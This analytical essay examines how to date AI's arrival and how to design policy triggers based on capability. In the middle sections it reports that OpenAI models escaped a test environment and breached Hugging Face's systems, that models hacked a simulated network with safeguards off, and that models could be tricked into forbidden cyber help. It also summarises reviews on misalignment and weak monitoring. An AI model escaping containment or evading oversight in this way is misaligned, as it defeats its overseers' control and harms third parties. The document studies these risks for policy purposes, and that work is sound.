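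This is close to what Greenspan told the rate-setting committee in 1998, when he warned that spending could outrun the extra supply that new technology would bring. Greenspan, however, believed the productivity gains had already begun, which in 1996 was a reason to leave interest rates alone. When Jefferson spoke in Brazil, Schneider reported that the Federal Reserve was likely to raise its rate by a quarter of a point in December 2026. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) likewise described lower inflation from AI as possible but not yet evident.

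Technology executives gave the Federal Reserve a very different picture. *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy* (Brown, 2026) reports that they described major productivity gains at a Fed conference in San Francisco in November. Their accounts may well be accurate for their own firms, as those of Crocker's manufacturers probably were in 1901. But software firms are a poor sample of the economy, because AI should help them first.

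The idea that AI's gains are real but delayed is older than ChatGPT. In 2018 Chad Syverson, one of the economists who later modelled the J-curve, told an audience at the Dallas Fed that advances in AI had not yet worked their way through the economy. Axios' *There is no productivity crisis, experts say* (2018) lists the parallels he drew with factories still without electric power in 1919 and the slow spread of computers in business. Syverson was talking about an earlier generation of AI, and his argument was reasonable. But disappointing years cannot disprove an explanation that gives no date for the payoff, and the same argument could have been made for hydrogen cars, which have not been widely adopted.

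### Is AGI a milestone at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a company's declaration of AGI should change nothing for businesses or policymakers. They wrote after OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, which some commentators were already calling AGI. They compare AGI with the atomic bomb, which gave the Manhattan Project a real milestone because nobody could doubt that it had gone off and its effects were immediate. They expect that AGI's arrival will be open to doubt and that its effects will not be immediate.

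Crossing a threshold will have no immediate effect, in their view, because AI changes the economy only as firms adopt it. Building useful products, training workers, reorganising firms and settling the legal questions take decades. Nobody will be able to observe the crossing either, because no particular level of capability has special importance. A system's eventual effect on the world depends on choices people make after its release, so we can judge only afterwards whether it was transformative.

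Brockman nearly agreed with that last point when he said that people would recognise AGI by looking back. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted declarations of AGI, pointing out that AI companies had promised it within a few years and had strong incentives to announce that some coming system was it.

Their reasoning holds up better than their history. They write that electricity, computing and the internet all took decades to spread. That is true of electricity and computing, but half of American adults were online about five years after the internet took off, and generative AI has spread faster still. Some of their evidence about AI is also out of date. In 2025 they pointed out that nobody had released a useful agent for booking travel, as a sign that general ability was still far from practical use. Agents such as Astra, which operate ordinary software directly, have narrowed that gap.

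The best reply to them is that some capabilities matter before they spread. Their argument concerns productivity, which depends on how many people use a technology and for how much of their work. But a single attacker with a system that can break into well-defended networks could do great damage even if no other business had adopted it. OpenAI rated Astra as the first of its models to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning it may find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. According to Fried, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that some of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

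Research is another case, because once someone has solved a mathematical problem, everyone can use the solution. AI research may work the same way, since a laboratory that used its own models to build better ones would benefit without selling anything. OpenAI told reporters that, for the first time, it had given other models a significant role in supervising the training. According to the summary in *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects AI systems to be improving themselves within a few years.

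Narayanan and Kapoor answer both points by distinguishing capability, which belongs to the system, from power, which depends on what people allow the system to do. On this view, the breach at Hugging Face came from a badly built test environment, and Brockman conceded in the interview that the environment had flaws. But a more capable system finds more of the flaws, and people can decide how much power to give a system only if their restrictions hold, so the distinction is hard to maintain in practice.

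On self-improvement, they admit that they could be wrong and call for early warning systems. They add that a system might meet a definition of AGI without being able to improve itself, or the reverse. This seems right, and it applies to cybersecurity as well. OpenAI delayed Astra for extra safety tests because of a specific finding about its ability to attack computer systems. Calling the model AGI led to no comparable step. The reply therefore shows that capability can matter before it spreads, but not that AGI is the threshold to watch.

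### Arrived, but not in the statistics

Brockman and the Federal Reserve's economists could both be right. Suppose Astra could outperform people at 60 percent of all work, measured by value. It would then have met the charter's definition on the day of its release. Suppose that in the first year firms used it for a twentieth of that work, or 3 percent of the total, and that the people using it produced a third more. National output per hour would rise by 1 percent.

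That gain is smaller than the normal year-to-year variation, so nobody could tell it from a slightly good year. If it recurred every year, it would take about nine years to confirm by the test of two typical errors. The published figures have had far less time than that to reflect such a gain. OpenAI launched Astra with only 27 days left in the third quarter of 2026, and at first only a limited group of organisations could use it.

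Pethokoukis (2025), in *The Age of AI*, suggests that economists will probably be the last people to declare an age of AI, because the gains from electricity and computers reached the statistics long after people could see the practical effects. That was generally true, though in 1964 a committee relying on productivity figures announced a revolution too soon. AI's absence from the statistics doesn't support Brockman's case that AGI has arrived, because a weak technology would be absent too.

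Scoring the claims of 2025 and 2026 requires putting each on a measure of arrival.

| Who and when | Claim | Measure | Nearest past statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | AI's economic effects will take decades | Effect on productivity; a forecast | David in 1990, on the slow payoff from computers |
| Altman, July 2026 | AGI is very close | Invention; a forecast without a date | Benjamin in 1886, on power from central stations |
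| Huang, August 2026 | AI is doing useful, profitable work | Take-off of adoption | *Time* in 1983, on the information revolution |
| Brockman, September 2026 | People will date AGI's creation to about now | Invention | Simon and Newell in 1957, on machines that think |
| Huang, September 2026 | AGI has arrived | None given; invention at most | General Electric in 1907, on the "ubiquity" of motors |
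| Carollo and colleagues, 2026 | The effect on national productivity looks small so far | Effect on productivity | The commission of 1966, which found no sharp break |
| Technology executives, November 2026 | AI has brought major productivity gains | Effect on productivity, in single firms | Crocker in 1901, on output in electrified plants |

Like Simon and Newell's claim, Brockman's is about what a machine can do and depends on an undefined word. But the evidence is very different. In 1957 Simon and Newell had a program that could prove theorems in elementary logic, whereas Astra solves almost every problem on a test that Epoch AI built to be hard for AI. The similarity is a reason to question the wording of Brockman's claim, but not a reason to expect him to be wrong.

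Huang and General Electric were both selling the equipment, which is a reason to look for other evidence, although sellers in the earlier cases were often right. Huang's August remark is the easier one to check, because Nvidia and its customers publish their accounts. Revenue shows that people are buying AI, but not how much more they produce with it.

Neither Brockman nor Huang claimed that AI had raised the productivity of the whole economy, as the Ad Hoc Committee wrongly claimed of computers in 1964. They would have come closer to that mistake if they had relied on the charter. Narayanan and Kapoor take the charter's definition to be about the work AI does in the world, and if they are right, the announcement would be premature by that definition, since most firms barely use AI. Listeners may still take the announcement as a claim about the work AI already does, as readers in the 1880s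 probably took the title *The Age of Electricity* as a claim about the work electricity already did.

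## What do the lags imply for policies triggered by AI capabilities?

Brockman's announcement of the AGI era changed no contract, because OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft had stopped depending on the term a few months earlier. Other rules do take effect when AI reaches a stated point, and the history of earlier technologies suggests that a poorly chosen trigger could make such a rule start decades early or years late.

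### Four kinds of trigger

A capability trigger takes effect when tests show that an AI system can do a specified thing. The leading AI companies have put such rules into their own safety frameworks. One example is the Critical level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the rating that OpenAI gave Astra. The level covers exploiting unknown flaws without help, and planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-protected systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High, which calls for safeguards before release. A Critical rating also calls for them during development.

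Laws now require some companies to have these frameworks but mostly let them choose their own thresholds. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. The code of practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act asks signatories to define risk tiers, largely by what a model can do, and to state their safeguards for each. A company can therefore get into legal trouble more easily for ignoring its own threshold than for setting it too high.

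The same laws use computing power to decide which models and companies they cover. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's law applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶. Companies can calculate in advance when they will cross these thresholds. If 10,000 chips each do 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, they reach the European threshold in about 12 days and the Californian one in about 116. But the amount of computation is a poor guide to what a model can do. If developers learn each year to train an equally capable model with a third of the computation, then after three years a model that once took 10²⁶ operations will take about 3.7 × 10²⁴, which is below both thresholds.

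A trigger can also be a declaration that AI has reached some capability. Under the partnership that OpenAI and Microsoft began in 2019, Microsoft's licence covered only technology from before AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached it. OpenAI could therefore end its largest investor's access to new technology by declaring AGI. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the companies had privately tied AGI to systems able to earn about $100 billion in profits, which is closer to an economic outcome than a capability. They argued over the clause in 2025, while OpenAI was seeking Microsoft's consent to restructure.

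Microsoft and OpenAI's October 2025 agreement required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI. It also extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including models built after AGI, but Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue would still end once the panel verified AGI. In April 2026, after years of dispute over how to recognise AGI, the companies dropped that condition too. The payments now run until 2030 regardless of technical progress, up to a total cap.

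An outcome trigger starts a policy when a measured result passes a set value. American states start paying extended unemployment benefits when the share of insured workers claiming benefits reaches 5 percent and is at least a fifth above its average in the same weeks of the previous two years. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed paying households automatically once the three-month average unemployment rate rose half a percentage point above its low of the past year. In an April 2026 policy paper, OpenAI suggested temporary benefits that would start when measures of disruption from AI passed agreed levels. The Federal Reserve sets interest rates more loosely, responding to inflation and employment without a fixed formula.

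### The timing condition

A trigger protects people only if

recognition time + response time < time until harm

with all three counted from the same moment. Recognition time is how long it takes to establish that the trigger point has come, and response time is how long the law, payment or safeguard then takes to work.

Suppose AI starts to raise trend productivity growth, and a government has promised to help displaced workers once it can confirm the rise. Under the updating rule that Edge and colleagues used, forecasters need nearly six years to recognise half of such a change. If the government then needs two more years to pass a law and set up offices, help arrives about eight years after the rise began. If heavy layoffs begin at year five, that is about three years late. Even if the law were ready and the response took only three months, help would still come more than a year late.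 With a trigger based on claims for unemployment benefit, help would arrive nine months after the layoffs began if officials needed six months of claims to be sure and three months to start paying.

Suppose a company finishes training a model twelve weeks before the planned release. Testing for dangerous capabilities takes three weeks and building safeguards takes six.

| | Outcome trigger | Capability trigger |
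|---|---|---|
| The clock starts when | AI begins to raise trend growth | Training ends |
| Recognition time | 6 years | 3 weeks |
| Response time | 2 years | 6 weeks |
| Time until harm | 5 years | 12 weeks |
| Result | 3 years late | 3 weeks to spare |

If the safeguards took twelve weeks instead of six, they would be ready three weeks after the planned release, but the company could postpone the release until then. A government cannot postpone layoffs in the same way. This control over the date is the main advantage of testing before release.

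The advantage disappears if harm can come from somewhere other than the release. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face's systems during a test. Someone might also steal a model, or another company might publish an equally capable one with open weights, which anyone can download and run. Britain's AI Security Institute points out that nobody can take back such a release and that users can remove the safeguards. It regards the gap between the best closed models and the best open ones as time for defenders to prepare. If open models catch up in eight months and hospitals need twelve to repair their networks, the hospitals are exposed for four months, however carefully the first company behaved.

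### A threshold dated within months

In December 2026, the institute could give a more precise date than almost any in the history of electricity or computers. That April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete "The Last Ones", the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder simulations in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security controls, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in.

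On 1 December the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had broken into the network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The institute gave all three models the same test, so it could place the change between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

The test conditions favoured the models. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The article concludes that the result doesn't show that anyone with the public version could break into a real company. An outside evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did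 not succeed against fully hardened targets. Astra scored 52 percent on evading detection, the skill that a network with active defenders would test, only one point more than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Still, the institute had clear evidence of a large change within a few months. Its own forecast was too cautious. Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reported that the institute had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer". Professional test builders can apparently misjudge the next step by months, even when they measure current capabilities well.

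The institute published its result three months after GPT-6 Astra came out, too late to affect that release. Before the release, the model did well enough in OpenAI's own tests that the company could not rule out the Critical level, and it treated that doubt as a reason for more safeguards. The institute's later result supports that rating. The National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

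Even if a trigger goes off in time, the response can fail. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59 percent chance of getting through at least once with Astra, and over 99 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI makes the model refuse more for accounts it considers risky, so the true figure may be much lower, though it is unlikely to be zero.

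### How far can such assessments be trusted?

Most company thresholds depend on the companies' own assessments. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. In May, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to change the public version of the report in response.

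In August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers did not intend, from very low to low. METR reviewed that part of Anthropic's report in October 2026. Its best guess was that the risk was low as of July, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

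This matters for capability triggers because reassurance based on a model's limits no longer holds once a more capable model arrives. When a test misses a danger, the result doesn't show it. The cyber tests are easier to trust, since a model either gets into the network or doesn't, and several organisations can check. It is much harder to test whether a model would behave badly when it thinks nobody is watching. METR's agreement with Anthropic's conclusion is only mild comfort, just as Greenspan's success in 1996 was only weak evidence for his method of judging productivity.

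### If-then commitments and their critics

Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who later joined Anthropic, argued for capability triggers in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Under such a commitment, if a model has a specified dangerous ability, the company must have specified safeguards in place or delay development or release. A leading example is a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. Before releasing it, the company would have to make it hard to steal and hard to trick into giving that guidance.

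Karnofsky's main argument is that people can agree on such a rule while disagreeing about when, or whether, the danger will come. Someone who expects no dangerous model for thirty years should find the promise easy to make. The rule also gives companies a reason to develop tests and safeguards beforehand, and their experience could later inform regulation. He accepted that early versions would be rough, but thought that waiting for a mature science of testing would take too long.

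The commitments have had some effect. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), including Karnofsky, explain in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that Anthropic's scaling policy had by then come into force mainly to deal with serious misuse by people. They wrote the report, which is about misaligned models, partly to practise for obligations that the policy might impose later, which is the kind of early preparation Karnofsky had hoped for.

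Critics object to basing the thresholds on capabilities. Siméon Campos, founder of SaferAI, argued in 2023 that in ordinary risk management, people first decide how likely and how severe a harm society will accept, and then work out the limits. A company that starts from a list of alarming abilities never has to say how much risk is acceptable. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any capability threshold matters much by itself, though the cyber results are hard to reconcile with their view.

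The other main objection is that a company can rewrite a promise when it becomes burdensome. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop on its own if its safeguards fell behind, and Karnofsky defended the change. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. A company may reasonably think that stopping alone would achieve little, but that makes the commitment weakest in the situation it was written for. The objection applies more to voluntary promises than to the if-then form, which a law could also use.

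A company also gains attention by declaring AGI, but it faces extra work and delay if it declares that a model has reached a dangerous level. OpenAI's rule is to act when it "cannot rule out" that a model has reached such a level, so an inconclusive test doesn't let the company avoid that work and delay. The rule works only if the company tests thoroughly enough to find reasons for doubt.

### Different harms, different clocks

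The historical record is an argument against basing economic policy on capability alone. Electricity and computers took decades to have a clear effect on national productivity. The committee that warned President Johnson in 1964 wanted a guaranteed income because of a revolution that had not yet reached the economy. If a government had promised new economic support on the day a company announced AGI, the support might have started in September 2026. A few days earlier, unemployment was 4.1 percent and claims for benefits were near their lowest level in decades, according to *In Our Time*, a speech by the Federal Reserve's chairman (Warsh, 2026).

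If a policy is triggered too early, it costs the government much less when payments go only to people who have been harmed. Paying 260 million adults $1,000 a year would cost $260 billion a year, or $2.6 trillion if the government started ten years too soon. Extra support for people who lose their jobs would cost little over the same ten years if few people lost their jobs.

AI's economic lag may be shorter than the earlier ones, for the reasons already given, but it will vary by sector. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued at a Federal Reserve conference in November 2026 that regulation and weak competition would keep AI from transforming health care, education and housing, limiting both job losses and productivity gains. Brown reports that at the same event, the head of the Providence health system said software that transcribes appointments was saving some doctors two to four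 hours a day. Both could be right, since a hospital can save its doctors hours of paperwork without changing how many patients it treats.

AI can be misused before most organisations have adopted it. If one user in a million has both the wish and the patience to attack a company's network, a model with 500 million users has 500 such users. The attackers need only a few working copies, while the defenders have to update thousands of organisations with old equipment and busy staff. Slow adoption delays defences as well as benefits, so the historical lag is a reason for more urgency about misuse.

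Attackers also have to learn and reorganise, and the simulated network had nobody defending it, so real attacks may do less damage than the simulation suggests. But it would be risky for a government to base its policy on criminals being slow to learn.

### The Federal Reserve's debate in 2026

The Federal Reserve has spent much of 2026 debating a policy that depends on dating AI's arrival. Before becoming its chairman in May, Kevin Warsh argued that AI would let the economy grow faster without more inflation, which could allow lower interest rates. By 1 June, Employ America (2026) reported that other officials had pushed back.

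In *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* (2026), St. Louis Fed president Alberto Musalem made the fullest case against acting early. He described himself as an optimist about AI, but his staff, using Kahn and Rich's method, put the probability that the economy had entered a period of fast productivity growth at only 25 percent. Growth in output per hour had slowed to 0.8 percent in the first quarter of 2026, and the AI boom was already adding to demand.

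If there is a 25 percent chance that faster growth has begun, it is three times as likely that it has not. Cutting rates is then the better choice only if failing to cut when growth has sped up would do more than three times as much harm as cutting when it has not. Musalem's reading of the 1970s suggests that cutting by mistake does a lot of harm. Policymakers in that decade overestimated the economy's potential, let inflation take hold, and needed a severe recession to end it. If the Federal Reserve waits and the gains turn out to be real, it can still cut later.

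Even certainty that the gains had arrived would not settle how to set interest rates. Musalem explained that a temporary rise in productivity mostly lowers inflation, but a lasting one can also raise demand, as Greenspan warned in 1998, and may call for higher rates. The optimists are therefore right only if the gains are large, have already begun, and do not raise demand faster than supply.

The comparison with the 1990s also helps them less than it seems to. When Greenspan held rates steady in 1996, trade, falling commodity prices and healthier public finances were also holding prices down, according to Musalem. The Federal Reserve's rate was 3.9 percent in October 2026, and inflation was 3.7 percent in the figures Warsh gave in August. That puts the inflation-adjusted rate close to zero, compared with over 3 percent in the late 1990s.

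In July the committee held its rate rather than making an early cut, and three of its twelve voting members wanted a rise, according to Axios' *Fed leaves rates steady, with internal dissent* (2026). At Jackson Hole in August, Warsh asked whether AI would cause a lasting rise in productivity, adding, "And if so, when?" He had set up a task force on the question, but said its advice would have no bearing on current decisions and that the main focus should be prices. *Kevin Warsh just challenged the Fed’s artificial speed limit on US growth* (2026), a supporter's article in the Washington Examiner, took the speech as an invitation to rethink how fast the country can grow.

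In September the Federal Open Market Committee raised its interest rate for the first time in three years. Market commentators were already citing heavy borrowing to build AI infrastructure as one reason for higher yields on government bonds, according to the *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* for that meeting (Federal Reserve, 2026). In October, *Warsh touts US economic resilience, keeps coy on next rate move* (Almazora, 2026) reported that Warsh, the Fed chairman, had himself linked the surge in AI investment to inflation. Later that month, *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed* (Levin, 2026) called his optimism about AI a long-run bet at a time when AI was adding to prices.

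The Fed's committee left the interest rate unchanged in October, though two members wanted it higher. ABC News' *Fed minutes* (2026) reports that nearly all officials expected a rise in December. In November Warsh still thought that AI might keep growth well above its long-run average by speeding up the production of ideas. *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that he also spent more time than before on the risks, including a fall in share prices if AI investments disappoint.

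The task force may restart the argument with its recommendations, which are due around the end of the year. The Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026) names its three leaders as Andreessen, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (on leave at Anthropic) and a Microsoft executive. All three have ties to companies that gain if people believe in AI's economic effects. Yet in November Andreessen forecast that those effects would be small enough to disappoint both optimists and pessimists, which his ties alone would not explain.

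### Designing a trigger

Using several indicators makes it less likely that one faulty measure will trigger a policy. Suppose three independent indicators each give a false alarm in 10 percent of years and catch a real change 70 percent of the time. A rule that requires any two to agree gives a false alarm in 2.8 percent of years and catches 78 percent of real changes. Real indicators are less independent. Labour productivity and total factor productivity come from the same national accounts, so a revision can move both. Requiring agreement also delays the policy until the second signal arrives, which is more acceptable for pensions and taxes than for cyberattacks. For a severe and fast harm, a single credible test should probably be enough to trigger a policy.

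Responding in stages limits the losses if a government acts too early. A capability result could start data collection and planning, widespread use by firms could start trial programmes, and job losses could start payments. For cyber capability, a company might first open a model only to vetted defenders and later to everyone. But opponents get a new chance to stop the policy at each stage, and a government can carry out only the cheap early stages and claim it has finished. Some harms would also happen too fast for a second stage to begin. The fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful attacks, for example, took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

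Governments can usually control how quickly they respond to a change better than how quickly they recognise it, and preparing before the trigger shortens the response. In March 2020, Congress wanted to replace laid-off workers' wages, but many state unemployment offices had computers too old to calculate each person's payment quickly, so Congress added a flat $600 a week to benefits. Many low earners got more than their jobs had paid. Better computers would have been useful in any recession, whatever the cause. Preparing for one particular AI risk is harder to justify, because the danger may never come and a plan written for today's models may be useless for the next ones. Patching networks and modernising benefit offices are safer investments than a detailed plan for AGI.

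Review dates let officials correct thresholds that were probably set wrong. The European Commission can change the computing threshold as training becomes more efficient, and a fixed date would make it harder to put off the decision. But companies can also prepare for a review, and may use it to weaken a rule just as it begins to burden them. Keeping the old rule in force until officials agree on a new one would protect a good threshold from lobbying, but it would also protect an obsolete one. A computing limit that nobody updates could end up covering ordinary models while missing small dangerous ones.
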